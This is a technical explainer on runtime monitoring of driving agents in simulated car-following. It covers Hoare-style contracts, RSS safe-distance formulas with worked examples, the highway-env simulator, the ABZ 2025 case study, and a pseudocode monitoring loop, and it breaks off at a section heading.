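# Runtime checking of pre-conditions and post-conditions for driving agents in simulated car-following

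## What is a pre-condition or post-condition check on a driving agent?

A driving agent is the software, often a trained neural network, that chooses a vehicle's actions. Engineers testing an agent in a simulator can specify what must be true before it acts (a pre-condition), what must be true afterwards (a post-condition) and what must stay true for the whole drive. A second program, the monitor, then checks whether the drive meets these conditions. Car-following, in which one vehicle drives behind another in the same lane, suits this method because the two vehicles' speeds and the gap between their bumpers describe most of the situation.

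In this example, the vehicle under test, known as the ego vehicle, travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The lead vehicle, directly ahead of it, travels at 25 m/s, and the gap between them is 40 metres. The agent observes these values and chooses to brake, hold its speed or accelerate. The simulator then moves all the traffic forward by one control cycle, the time between the agent's decisions, which is one second here. If the agent holds its speed while the lead vehicle brakes at 5 m/s², the ego vehicle covers 30 metres in that second and the lead vehicle covers 22.5, so the gap shrinks to 32.5 metres.

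The condition "the gap is greater than zero" holds at the start and end of this cycle, yet by the end the ego vehicle is too close to stop safely. If it can also brake at 5 m/s², it needs 90 metres to stop from 30 m/s. The lead vehicle, now at 20 m/s, needs only 40 metres, so the ego vehicle has 72.5 metres available, including the remaining gap. If the lead vehicle keeps braking, the two will collide whatever the agent does next. If the agent had braked at once, it would have stopped with 12.5 metres to spare. A useful check therefore has to connect the situation before the action, the action itself and the resulting situation.

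### Contracts for programs

The form of such a check comes from program logic. In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare proposed reasoning about programs with what are now known as Hoare triples, usually written {P} C {Q}. The triple means that if P holds before the command C runs, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. P is the pre-condition and Q the post-condition. A programmer can put both into the code as assertions, which halt the program when they are false:

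```
assert 0 <= speed <= 40           # pre-condition
new_speed = max(0, speed - 5)     # brake at 5 m/s² for one second
assert 0 <= new_speed <= speed    # post-condition
```

A runtime check differs from a proof mainly in how many inputs it covers. When these lines run, they test only the speed they receive, whereas proving the Hoare triple they express would cover every speed from 0 to 40.

In the 1980s, Bertrand Meyer turned the same idea into a way of organising software, called design by contract, and built it into his programming language Eiffel. The caller of a routine must satisfy the pre-condition, and the routine must then satisfy the post-condition. A failed check therefore shows which code needs fixing. If a speed of −3 arrives, the first assertion fails, and the error is in the code that supplied the number. Without that assertion, the braking line would return 0, the last assertion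 would fail, and a programmer might waste time looking for a mistake in a correct formula.

Contracts also contain invariants, which for a drive are conditions that must hold at every step, such as a speed between 0 and 40. If the speed starts in that range, the braking line keeps it there no matter how many times it runs. An invariant is inductive if every permitted action preserves it, whatever the modelled environment does.

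### When the program is a car in traffic

A driving agent is also a program, but the relevant conditions concern positions and speeds on a road, which the agent doesn't set directly. It issues a command, the car responds over time according to physics, and other drivers act in the meantime.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, show how a contract can take this in. They describe two cars on one lane as a loop. The other car picks any acceleration within its physical limits. The ego vehicle's controller picks its own, or sits out this pass of the loop if it last ran less than T seconds ago. Differential equations then move both cars, and the loop repeats any number of times. Simplified, their safety claim for an ego vehicle that drives behind is:

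```
assumptions → [ (other car; ego controller; physics)* ] gap ≥ 0
```

The square brackets mean "after every possible run of". The line is a Hoare triple in different notation, with the whole drive in place of the command. Because the physics step may stop at any instant, the claim also covers the time between decisions. This matters because a car that decides once a second travels 30 metres between decisions at motorway speed.

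Because the other driver acts freely, two cycles can begin with the same observation and the same action and still end differently. Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues point out in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time* that another vehicle may brake in the first half of the agent's cycle and accelerate in the second. A post-condition can therefore concern either the action ("if the gap is too short, the agent brakes") or the resulting situation ("the gap is still positive one second later"). The agent fully controls its choice of action but only partly controls the situation, so a breach of a condition on the situation needs more investigation before anyone blames the agent.

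### Assumption or trigger

The word "pre-condition" has two uses in work on driving, and mixing them up leads to wrong verdicts.

A pre-condition can mean an assumption about the environment that the agent may rely on. Prebet and colleagues assume that neither car exceeds a speed limit V, that the other car brakes no harder than a known maximum, and that the ego vehicle observes the road at least every T seconds. Their guarantee covers only situations where these assumptions hold. If the lead vehicle hits a fallen bridge and stops dead, it has slowed faster than the model permits, so a collision does not show that the agent broke its contract. It may show that the assumption was a poor one, which is the fault of the people who wrote the specification or approved the car for that road.

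A pre-condition can also be a trigger, a condition that makes a driving rule apply. One rule from Bombarda and colleagues requires the ego vehicle to slow down whenever the distance to the vehicle in front is at or below a computed safe distance. At longer distances, the rule does not apply. An unmet trigger does not indicate a fault, and it is normal on an empty road.

Both kinds of pre-condition, assumptions and triggers, go on the left side of a logical implication. If the assumptions hold and the trigger is true, the requirement must be met. An implication counts as true whenever its left side is false, so a monitor that records only the truth of the whole formula will log a "pass" when there is no car in sight or when the simulator broke the assumptions. To distinguish these cycles from ones in which the agent met the requirement, the monitor has to log the assumptions, trigger and requirement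 separately.

| Assumptions | Trigger | Requirement | What the monitor should record |
|---|---|---|---|
| hold | true | met | a pass |
| hold | true | broken | a violation, with the agent as first suspect |
| hold | false | not in force | nothing tested; over a whole run, a vacuous pass |
| fail | either | either | no verdict on the agent; examine the simulator or the assumption |

In the second row, the agent is the first thing to check, but it may not be at fault, because the rule may have been impossible to satisfy. A car that starts a run at 30 m/s, 5 metres behind a stationary truck, will hit it under any controller. Prebet and colleagues exclude such starts from their theorem.

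Fault is harder to assign when the agent's own actions help determine whether a pre-condition holds. In ordinary software, the caller and the routine are different pieces of code, but a driving agent starts each control cycle in a situation that its earlier actions helped create. In the example above, the agent began with a gap long enough to avoid a crash by braking, and by holding its speed it created one that was too short. A tester who lists "the gap is long enough to stop" as an assumption for every cycle would excuse this error. The excuse would be fair if another car had cut in and left the same short gap. Prebet and colleagues assume an adequate gap only at the start of the drive, then require each permitted action to preserve it. This makes the adequate gap an inductive invariant, which the controller is responsible for maintaining.

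### The simulator and the ABZ 2025 case study

Much of the work on such conditions uses highway-env, an open-source simulator of motorway traffic that Edouard Leurent released in 2018. It is simple, and fast enough for training agents by reinforcement learning, in which they learn by trial, error and reward. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, the agent by default makes one decision per second and the simulator updates the traffic 15 times a second, so each control cycle spans 15 steps of simulated motion. The default reward subtracts 1 for a collision, and it adds up to 0.4 for speed, on a scale from 20 to 30 m/s, and up to 0.1 for keeping to the right. An agent can therefore offset the collision penalty by driving faster, whereas a post-condition that forbids collisions is violated by any collision, whatever the speed.

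The other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000 in a study of traffic jams. Its inputs, as *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants* lists them, are a car's own speed, its gap to the car in front and the difference between the two speeds. Its output is an acceleration. Farama Foundation's *Behavior* page gives the version in highway-env:

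```
dv/dt = a · [ 1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (d* / d)² ]
d*    = d₀ + T·v + v·Δv / (2·√(a·b))
```

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the driver's desired speed, d the distance to the car in front and Δv the rate of approach. The desired distance d* is the sum of a minimum distance d₀, a time headway T multiplied by the speed, and a term that grows when the car is closing in. The constants a and b are a normal acceleration and a comfortable deceleration, and the exponent δ sets how acceleration falls as the car nears v₀. For example, if a car drives at 25 m/s behind another at the same speed, with v₀ = 30, a = 3, δ = 4, d₀ = 10 and T = 1.5, the desired distance is 47.5 metres. At a distance of 95 metres the car accelerates at about 0.8 m/s², and at 40 metres it brakes at about 2.7 m/s². A companion rule named MOBIL determines when these cars change lanes.

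A lead vehicle controlled by the model adjusts early to the traffic ahead of it and, as Prebet and colleagues observe, seldom makes an emergency stop. A contract may therefore guarantee safety when the lead vehicle brakes hard, but runs in the default simulator rarely test that guarantee.

Several groups use the same case study from ABZ 2025, a conference on formal methods that describe a system by its states and the operations that change them. The proceedings, Leuschel and Ishikawa's *Rigorous State-Based Methods* (2025), contain five case-study papers. Michael Leuschel, Fabian Vu and Kristin Rutenkolk wrote the specification, *Safety Controller for Autonomous Driving on Highways*. Its central safety requirement, labelled SAF, is that no collision occurs. According to Bombarda and colleagues, its assumptions are that at least one vehicle is on the highway, all vehicles drive in the same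 direction, the number of lanes stays constant, and a controlled vehicle observes its surroundings at a fixed interval. For the safe gap, it suggests the RSS distance, a minimum following distance computed from speeds, response time and braking limits.

In the single-lane task, the agent can speed up, slow down or keep its speed. In the multi-lane task, it can also move left or right. The organisers supplied a base agent and an adversarial agent for each task, all trained by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the long-run reward of each action and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Training penalised the base agent for collisions and rewarded it for speed and for keeping right. It rewarded the adversarial agent for collisions, speed and frequent lane changes, which makes that agent useful for testing whether a monitor detects anything. A standard test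 run lasts 40 simulated seconds.

The project's repository, *ABZ 2025 Case Study*, illustrates the intended behaviour with five short scenarios. In one, the ego vehicle closes in on a slower car and brakes. In another, it stays in its lane because moving to the centre would violate the safety distance. Colours in effect show the triggers by distinguishing vehicles in the same lane whose distance is relevant now, vehicles whose distance would become relevant after a lane change, and vehicles that can be ignored for the next cycle.

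Some details of the set-up affect what a condition means in code. Bombarda and colleagues worked out several of these by reading the simulator's source and experimenting. Observed positions are vehicle centres, so a monitor has to subtract a vehicle length to get the gap. The agent receives data on its own vehicle and the four closest vehicles in front, up to 200 metres away. If all four are in other lanes, the observation omits the lead vehicle, and a trigger computed from that observation is false even though there is a car ahead in the agent's lane.

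The action names can also be misleading. The specification says the agents should operate the brake directly, but Prebet and colleagues found that the supplied agents instead raise or lower a target speed in steps of 5 m/s, and a simple controller adjusts the car's speed towards that target. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, the "brake" action lowers the target to 15 m/s and the car still speeds up. A post-condition that only checks whether the agent chose to brake would pass in that cycle.

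### Checking, enforcing, testing and proving

Checking evaluates the conditions on a drive and reports violations, but does not change the agent's actions. Enforcing replaces an action that would break a condition before the vehicle carries it out. Scenario-based testing selects or generates the traffic situations in which the agent drives. Proving shows mathematically that a model or program meets its specification in every case the specification covers.

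Work on highway agents includes examples of most of these, and of some mixtures. Bombarda and colleagues built an enforcer that lets the agent choose an action and then overwrites the choice if necessary. *Simulation and Code Generation for Validation and Verification of Formal B Models* (Vu, 2025) uses a formal model to determine in advance which actions are safe, and the agent executes only those. Betancourt and Castiglioni (2025), in *On The Road Again (Safely)*, wrote their own highway agent and applied statistical model checking, which estimates from many random runs how likely a property is to hold. *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers* (Nenchev, Imrie and Gerasimou, 2025) uses proofs to verify the controller's code itself, offline, rather than a model of it.

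The same condition can serve more than one of these purposes. Prebet and colleagues used their proof to derive an arithmetic formula that determines which actions are safe in which situations. They used the formula to override a neural network's unsafe actions with a fallback, to restrict the network to its most probable safe action, and to search mathematically for situations in which the network would select an unsafe action.

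## How is safe following written as conditions that can be checked?

The simplest condition for car-following is that the gap stays above zero. As the earlier braking example showed, this condition can still hold after a crash has become unavoidable. By the time it fails, the decision that caused the crash may have been made many control cycles earlier.

### States that are already lost

This condition misses what roboticists call inevitable collision states. The survey *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) describes these as states from which a vehicle will eventually hit something whatever path it takes.

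*Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022) makes a similar distinction for a car that must stop before a critical position, such as a traffic light or the rear of a lead vehicle. A state is forbidden if the car is still moving beyond that position. It is inadmissible if the car has not yet broken the requirement but can no longer avoid doing so. In the remaining states, which are admissible, the controller can still guarantee that the car stops in time. A useful check at each step is whether the current state is admissible.

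Mehdipour and colleagues report that computing the full set of inevitable collision states in general traffic takes too long to do while driving. Car-following is easier because motion within a lane is monotone: if the lead vehicle brakes harder at any moment, it will be further back at every later moment. A gap long enough for the hardest possible braking is therefore long enough for any gentler braking, so the monitor has to check only one case.

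### Comparing two stopping points

A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v stops in v/b seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2b) metres.

Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s and the lead vehicle at 25 m/s. The ego vehicle can always brake at 4 m/s² or more, while the lead vehicle may brake at up to 8 m/s². The limits differ because it is safest to assume the worst case, in which the ego vehicle has the weakest braking that its tyres, load and road surface will deliver and the lead vehicle brakes as hard as it can.

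The ego vehicle needs 900/8 = 112.5 metres to stop, and the lead vehicle needs at least 625/16 = 39.1. The gap has to cover the difference, which is 73.4 metres. With v and u as the speeds of the ego and lead vehicles, and b and B as their braking limits, the condition is:

```
gap > max(0, v²/(2b) − u²/(2B))
```

A state that meets this condition is recoverable, meaning that the ego vehicle can avoid hitting the lead vehicle by braking at b from that moment on, provided the lead vehicle brakes no harder than B. When the lead vehicle is much faster, the difference is negative, so the gap only has to be positive.

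The formula compares only where the vehicles stop, which is enough as long as the lead vehicle can brake at least as hard as the ego vehicle. Under this assumption, when both brake at their limits, the gap is smallest either at the start or when the ego vehicle has stopped. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, identifies the assumption as crucial to the proof.

Comparing stopping distances can miss a collision when the ego vehicle brakes harder than the lead vehicle. For example, an ego vehicle braking at 8 m/s² from 30 m/s needs 56.25 metres to stop, and a lead vehicle braking at 4 m/s² from 20 m/s needs 50 metres, so an initial gap of 10 metres looks sufficient. But after 2.5 seconds, when both are travelling at 10 m/s, the ego vehicle has travelled 12.5 metres farther than the lead vehicle, so the two have already collided.

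### Allowing for one control cycle

In a recoverable state, the ego vehicle stays safe if it brakes now. If the agent chooses any other action, it cannot brake until the next control cycle, so that action requires a longer gap to the vehicle ahead.

With a cycle of one second, an ego vehicle that holds its speed travels 30 metres before it can start to brake, so the gap must exceed 73.4 + 30 = 103.4 metres. If it instead accelerates at 2 m/s², it travels 31 metres, reaches 32 m/s and then needs another 128 metres to stop, for a total of 159 metres. The lead vehicle's stopping distance is 39.1 metres, so the gap must exceed 159 − 39.1 = 119.9 metres.

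Prebet and colleagues express this allowance as a correction term. In positive braking rates, with a as the chosen acceleration and T as the cycle time, it is:

```
extra distance = (1 + a/b) · (v·T + ½·a·T²)
```

The right-hand bracket is the distance travelled during the cycle, and a/b accounts for the change in speed. The result is 30 metres for holding speed, 46.5 metres (1.5 × 31) for accelerating, and zero for braking at 4 m/s².

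Prebet and colleagues use a car's actual deceleration if it will stop before the cycle ends, because it never reaches a later braking phase. If a car is braking harder than b, they do not count the extra deceleration, because only b is certain to remain available.

### The RSS distance, term by term

The best-known form of the condition comes from the company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care in tort law. One of its rules is not to hit someone from behind.

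They call a gap safe if the rear car avoids a collision in the following worst case. The front car brakes at up to b_max. The rear car accelerates at up to a_max during a response time ρ, then brakes at b_min or more until it stops. The smallest such gap is the RSS distance:

```
d_RSS = max(0, v·ρ + ½·a_max·ρ² + (v + a_max·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − u²/(2·b_max))
```

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example (m) |
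|---|---|---|
| v·ρ | distance covered at the initial speed during the response time | 30.0 |
| ½·a_max·ρ² | additional distance from accelerating during that time | 1.0 |
| (v + a_max·ρ)²/(2·b_min) | braking distance from the higher speed | 128.0 |
| −u²/(2·b_max) | distance the lead vehicle still covers while stopping | −39.1 |
| Total | RSS distance | 119.9 |

When the response time ρ is one control cycle, the RSS distance equals the gap required for full acceleration. RSS does not specify what the rear car does during its response time, so the formula has to cover the worst choice, which is full acceleration. A monitor that receives the agent's chosen action can be less strict. At a gap of 110 metres, the per-action condition permits the agent to hold its speed, whereas a rule based only on the RSS distance would require braking.

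The response time ρ must be at least one cycle, since the gap may become too short just after the agent has measured it. Any delay in the brakes must be added to ρ. With ρ set to zero, the formula gives 73.4 metres, the same distance as the recoverable-state condition.

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous once the gap is shorter than the RSS distance, and the rear car must then make a "proper response". For up to ρ seconds the rear car may do anything except accelerate harder than a_max. After that it must brake at b_min or more until the gap is safe again, and a stationary car must not set off. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes the result as a control envelope, in which the car may accelerate or brake freely within its physical limits at a safe distance and must otherwise carry out the prescribed manoeuvre.

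A gap below the RSS distance is therefore not a violation in itself. Suppose the gap in the example is 125 metres, so the ego vehicle may hold its speed, and the lead vehicle brakes fully for one second. The gap falls to 116 metres, and the RSS distance rises to 140.9 metres because the lead vehicle has slowed to 17 m/s. The agent has done nothing wrong, and the state is still recoverable, which requires a gap of only 94.4 metres.

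Under Hasuo's definition, a vehicle complies if, at each moment, either the RSS condition holds or the vehicle is carrying out a proper response that it began while the condition held. A monitor that requires the gap to exceed the RSS distance at every step would wrongly report a fault if the gap fell below that distance during such a response.

### One second from a gap of 100 metres

If the gap is 100 metres and the speeds are the same, the state is recoverable with 26.6 metres to spare, but the gap is too short for the following vehicle to hold its speed. In the next second, the lead vehicle brakes as hard as it can, travels 21 metres and slows to 17 m/s.

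| Agent's action | Gap after one second (m) | Gap needed to be recoverable (m) | Still recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 4 m/s² | 93.0 | 66.4 | yes |
| Hold speed | 91.0 | 94.4 | no |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 90.0 | 109.9 | no |

The gap is almost the same in all three rows. The outcomes differ because of the ego vehicle's speed, which a check on distance alone would miss.

If the agent holds its speed for that second and then brakes at 4 m/s² while the lead vehicle continues to a stop, the ego vehicle hits it at about 5 m/s, 7.2 seconds after the mistaken decision. A check that the gap is positive would pass at the end of seven consecutive cycles, whereas the recoverable-state check fails at the end of the first.

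### The resulting contract

| Part of the contract | Condition for car-following |
|---|---|
| Pre-condition: assumptions | The lead vehicle never reverses or brakes harder than B; the ego vehicle can always brake at b; the agent decides at least every T seconds; the drive starts in a recoverable state |
| Pre-condition: trigger | The gap is at or below the distance required for a particular action |
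| Post-condition on the action | The agent does not choose that action; if no other action is available, it brakes at b or more |
| Post-condition on the result | The state is recoverable at the end of the cycle |
| Inductive invariant | The state is recoverable |

The invariant is inductive because of how the two vehicles' stopping points move. The lead vehicle's stopping point is where it would come to rest if it braked at B from now on. This point stays still while the lead vehicle brakes at B and moves forward under any gentler action, so it never moves towards the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle's stopping point also stays still while the ego vehicle brakes at b. Any gentler action moves it forward by the extra distance calculated above, and the contract permits that action only if there is room. The ego vehicle's stopping point therefore remains behind the lead vehicle's in every cycle.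 Prebet and colleagues give a machine-checked proof of this argument.

Both post-conditions are worth checking because they can disagree. Suppose the agent holds its speed at a gap of 100 metres and the lead vehicle happens to hold its speed too. The gap shrinks to 95 metres and the state remains recoverable, so the check on the result passes. The check on the action correctly fails, because the agent relied on the lead vehicle not braking.

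If the action was permitted but the result is not recoverable, one of the assumptions must have failed. The lead vehicle may have braked harder than B, or the ego vehicle's motion may not have matched the action's name.

### RSS in signal temporal logic

The contract covers one cycle at a time, but a proper response can last for several seconds. Temporal logics express requirements that span several cycles, using operators such as G ("at all times"), F ("eventually") and U ("until"). Signal temporal logic (STL) applies these operators to real-valued quantities in real time. A speed limit over a 40-second run becomes G[0,40](v < v_max). Mehdipour and colleagues found STL to be the preferred logic for specifying rules of the road.

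Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019), in *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety (RSS) Rules for Automated Vehicles*, put the RSS rules into STL so that engineers could use them in designing, training, testing and controlling automated vehicles. A simplified version of the following rule, partly in words, is:

```
G ( onset → [ for up to ρ seconds, or until safe:   a ≤ a_max ]
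        and [ from then on, until safe:   a ≤ −b_min,  or the car is at rest ] )
```

Here "onset" is true at the moment the gap stops being safe. The formula allows short gaps but requires the right behaviour after one appears, in line with Hasuo's definition of compliance.

STL also defines robustness, a number that measures by how much a trace satisfies or violates a formula. For a requirement that the gap always exceed some distance, robustness is the smallest value of the gap minus that distance at any time in the trace. In the one-second example above, the recoverable-state condition has a robustness of 26.6 metres if the agent brakes and −3.4 metres if it holds its speed.

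Hasuo proposes the same surplus as a safety score. The minimum distance between vehicles, a common alternative, leaves out speed. A score for the full proper-response rule is harder to interpret, because that rule combines distances in metres with accelerations in m/s², and the tester has to decide how to scale them against each other.

Using RSS also means testers have fewer thresholds to choose. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) translates an important class of the standard's critical driving scenarios into STL. It defines danger using the RSS distance and reports that few parameters needed tuning as a result.

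### RSS in a program logic

Hasuo describes an RSS condition as "instantly checkable" because it refers only to current positions and speeds. It still guarantees something about the future, as the pre-condition of a Hoare triple does. But an ordinary triple is not quite sufficient for driving because it describes only the start and end of a program. For example, a car that hit another vehicle and then stopped would satisfy the post-condition "the car is at rest".

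Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic*, therefore introduced a logic called dFHL, short for differential Floyd–Hoare logic. Its programs can contain differential equations, and its statements include a safety condition that must hold throughout the run. A later version also separates out the assumptions about the environment. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Automated Driving*, use it for car-following, in essence as follows:

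```
assume throughout:     lead speed ≥ 0  and  lead braking ≤ b_max
pre-condition:         gap > d_RSS
program:               accelerate at a_max for ρ seconds,
                       then brake at b_min until stopped
post-condition:        ego speed = 0
guarantee throughout:  the ego vehicle stays behind the lead vehicle
```

Their proof needs an invariant for each phase of the program. During the response time, the gap must be at least the RSS distance computed with the remaining response time. Once braking starts, no response time remains and the invariant becomes the recoverable-state condition. In the example, the response-time allowance falls from 46.5 metres to zero over the one-second response time.

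The post-condition can also state a goal, which is useful because a parked car satisfies every rule about safe following. Hasuo and colleagues call this extension goal-aware RSS. Their main example is a vehicle that must cross lanes used by other traffic and stop at a particular place on the shoulder. Even if it avoids collisions, it may never reach the shoulder if it keeps braking to let others past, or may overshoot its target if it waits too long.

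The method splits the manoeuvre into stages and works backwards, as *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) explains. The post-condition of the last stage is that the car has stopped at the target. The engineer derives the conditions under which that stage will succeed, such as the right lane, a low enough speed and enough road ahead. Those conditions become the post-condition of the previous stage, and so on back to the start. A rule of ordinary Hoare logic joins the stages: if program α leads from A to B, and β leads from B to C, then running α and then β leads from A to C.

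Guaranteeing that a car reaches its goal requires stronger assumptions than guaranteeing that it avoids a crash. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) describes a pull-over rule that relies on the other vehicles keeping a constant speed. When another vehicle changes speed, the controller falls back on ordinary RSS, which still protects against collisions but doesn't guarantee that the car will reach its stopping place. A monitor for goal-aware rules should therefore record separately whether the assumptions for reaching the goal held and whether those for avoiding a collision held.

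### Choosing the parameters

The form of the condition follows from physics, but choosing its parameters requires judgement, and the choice has a large effect on the distance. The table gives the RSS distance for the same two speeds, 30 and 25 m/s, with one parameter changed at a time.

| Parameter values | RSS distance (m) |
|---|---|
| ρ = 1 s, a_max = 2, b_min = 4, b_max = 8 m/s² | 119.9 |
| Response time 0.3 s | 87.1 |
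| Maximum lead braking 6 m/s² | 106.9 |
| No limit on lead braking | 159.0 |
| Guaranteed ego braking 6 m/s² | 77.3 |
| Guaranteed ego braking 1 m/s², as on ice | 503.9 |

The 0.3-second response time appears, with the same three acceleration values as in the first row, in an example that Hasuo quotes from a calibration of RSS against recorded human driving. The one-second value is the default decision interval in highway-env. An agent that decides once a second thus needs a gap about 33 metres longer than a car that responds in 0.3 seconds. Delays elsewhere in the system also count towards ρ. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) uses RSS to assess driving software that runs outside the vehicle, for which ρ would have to include the network delay.

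With cautious values, the RSS condition flags ordinary driving. If both vehicles travel at 30 m/s, the first row's values give an RSS distance of 102.8 metres, whereas the two-second gap that drivers commonly learn to keep is 60 metres. The 60-metre gap is just enough for a recoverable state, which requires 56.3 metres, but too short for the agent to hold its speed for another second.

The simulator's own traffic can have the same problem. With the Intelligent Driver Model values used earlier, a car at 25 m/s settles about 66 metres behind another at the same speed, which is less than the RSS distance of 78.1 metres for a one-second response. But these cars update their acceleration 15 times a second, and the RSS distance for a response time of 1/15 second is 41.6 metres. A monitor that applied the agent's response time to these cars would report faults that do not exist.

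If the monitor assumes optimistic braking limits, it can accept unsafe gaps. Suppose it assumes that the lead vehicle brakes at no more than 8 m/s², but the vehicle can reach 10. At the original speeds, a gap of 75 metres passes the recoverable-state check. If the lead vehicle then brakes at 10 m/s² and the ego vehicle responds immediately at 4 m/s², they collide at about 7 m/s. Overestimating the ego vehicle's braking is worse. If the monitor assumes 6 m/s² when the ego vehicle can only reach 4, it accepts a gap of 50 metres. The vehicles can then collide at almost 14 m/s, even if the lead vehicle brakes at no more than the assumed 8 m/s².

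Testers also need to settle what b_min means before they interpret a violation. Prebet and colleagues use it for the braking that the car can always deliver, so an unrecoverable state means that a crash may be unavoidable. Hasuo describes it as the maximum comfortable braking rate, so the same result may mean only that the car will have to brake uncomfortably hard. In the table for the 100-metre gap, the agent that held its speed needs 94.4 metres if it brakes at 4 m/s², but 38.2 metres if it can brake at 8 m/s². Testers who care about both comfort and crashes can evaluate the condition twice, once with each value.

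An ego vehicle already at top speed cannot accelerate during its response time, so in the ABZ 2025 case study Bombarda and colleagues set a_max to zero in the formula for the required gap. If the vehicle would reach top speed partway through the cycle, they keep the standard formula, which makes the required gap slightly longer than necessary.

The other limit is the distance over which the agent observes traffic, which is 200 metres. Bombarda and colleagues note that the safe distance can exceed this. With guaranteed braking of 4 m/s², a car at 40 m/s needs 200 metres to stop behind a stationary vehicle even if it reacts instantly, and 240 metres if it holds its speed for one second first. With that delay, it can stop within 200 metres only if it is travelling below about 36 m/s. If it may drive faster, the specification must assume that no vehicle ahead is close to standing still.

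That assumption can also fail at short range, because a lead vehicle may change lanes and reveal a stopped vehicle. Mehdipour and colleagues describe two remedies, detecting vehicles further ahead and assuming that a stationary obstacle is hidden behind the lead vehicle.

### Are worst-case distances practical in dense traffic?

Critics object that a rule based on worst cases would make an automated car useless on a busy road. If 5-metre vehicles travelling at 30 m/s all kept gaps of 102.8 metres, a lane would carry about 1,000 vehicles an hour, roughly half the capacity of a busy motorway lane. Other drivers would also move into such long gaps, and the automated car would have to brake each time to restore its distance.

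*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) argues that safe following distances on an icy hill and on flat, dry pavement differ so much that a single worst-case value is unlikely to produce a car that people want to use.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept much of this. They list usefulness among the goals of RSS and warn that overly defensive driving would confuse other drivers and block traffic. With no limit on how hard the lead vehicle can brake, a car would have to treat every moving vehicle ahead as stationary. They propose that RSS cover only reasonable worst cases and that regulators decide what is reasonable. The values may differ between robotic and human drivers and between dry, wet and icy roads.

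*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* offers a compatible solution: divide operating conditions into many small regions, each with its own strict bounds and safety argument. Hasuo also points to work that adds swerving to the permitted responses. This shortens the required gap, because a car that can steer around an obstacle does not always need room to stop behind it.

The figures support this reply. With a response time of 0.3 seconds and guaranteed braking of 6 m/s², the RSS distance at 30 m/s falls to 30.9 metres, and the lane could carry about 3,000 vehicles an hour. The objection therefore applies much more to one fixed set of cautious values than to the formula. However, the shorter distances are safe only if the car can react that quickly and brake that hard, and can recognise when the road has become too slippery for the values in use.

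The objection is weaker in a simulator, where a needless alarm takes up some of an engineer's time, than on a motorway, where needless braking can endanger the car behind. The response times and braking limits are also set in code, so the tester can look them up instead of guessing. The tester must still use judgement for the lead vehicle, because the hardest braking its program permits may be far stronger than anything it does in a normal run. Setting b_max to the permitted limit keeps the guarantee valid for every manoeuvre the simulator can produce, but causes more alarms. There are fewer alarms if b_max is set to the strongest braking seen in past runs, but the guarantee no longer holds once a lead vehicle brakes harder than that.

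## How is a check run on a simulated drive?

After testers choose the conditions and their parameters, the monitor must evaluate the conditions in every control cycle. The formulas need two speeds in m/s and a gap in metres, which the simulator may not supply directly.

### The monitoring loop

In highway-env, each value in the agent's observation is between −1 and 1. Bombarda and colleagues explain that the ego vehicle's position and speed are absolute, while those of the other vehicles are relative to the ego vehicle. A monitor has to undo both the scaling and the conversion to relative values.

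Suppose a position of 1 means 200 metres and a speed of 1 means 80 m/s. An ego vehicle with a speed of 0.375 is then travelling at 30 m/s. If the lead vehicle has a position of 0.525 and a speed of −0.0625, both relative to the ego vehicle, its centre is 105 metres ahead and it is 5 m/s slower, so it is travelling at 25 m/s. If both vehicles are 5 metres long, half of each lies between the two centres, so the gap is 100 metres.

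Mistakes here produce wrong verdicts. A monitor that doesn't subtract the vehicle length overstates every gap by 5 metres. If it uses the relative speed of −5 m/s as the lead vehicle's actual speed, it calculates a stopping distance of 1.6 metres instead of 39.1. With the braking limits used earlier (4 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 8 m/s² for the lead vehicle), it requires a gap of 110.9 metres instead of 73.4 and reports a violation in a recoverable state.

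The following loop checks one rule: the agent must brake when the gap is too short for it to hold its speed for another cycle. The loop assumes a single lane with a lead vehicle always present.

```
before = read_state(sim)                     # 1. read v, u and gap, in m/s and metres
log_start(before.gap > gap_to_recover(before))

while sim.running():
    trigger = before.gap <= gap_to_hold(before)      # 2. evaluate the pre-condition
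    action  = agent.choose(sim.observation())        # 3. record the action
    sim.advance(action)                              #    run one control cycle
    after   = read_state(sim)                        # 4. read the new state

    assumed   = before.u - after.u <= B * T          # 5. did the lead brake within its limit?
    action_ok = (action == BRAKE)                    # 6. post-condition on the action
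    result_ok = after.gap > gap_to_recover(after)    #    post-condition on the result
    log(before, action, after, assumed, trigger, action_ok, result_ok)   # 7. log
    before = after
```

In the earlier example, the agent held its speed at a gap of 100 metres, less than the 103.4 metres required, and the lead vehicle braked fully. The log would record that the assumption held, the trigger was true and both post-conditions failed. A fuller check would also test whether the "brake" action slowed the ego vehicle by at least the guaranteed amount.

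The monitor has to keep the state from before the action, because the agent made its choice in that state. In the earlier case of a 125-metre gap, the agent was allowed to hold its speed, but one second later the gap was 116 metres and holding speed required 124.4 metres. A monitor that paired the action with this later state would report a correct decision as a violation.

### Four types of assertion

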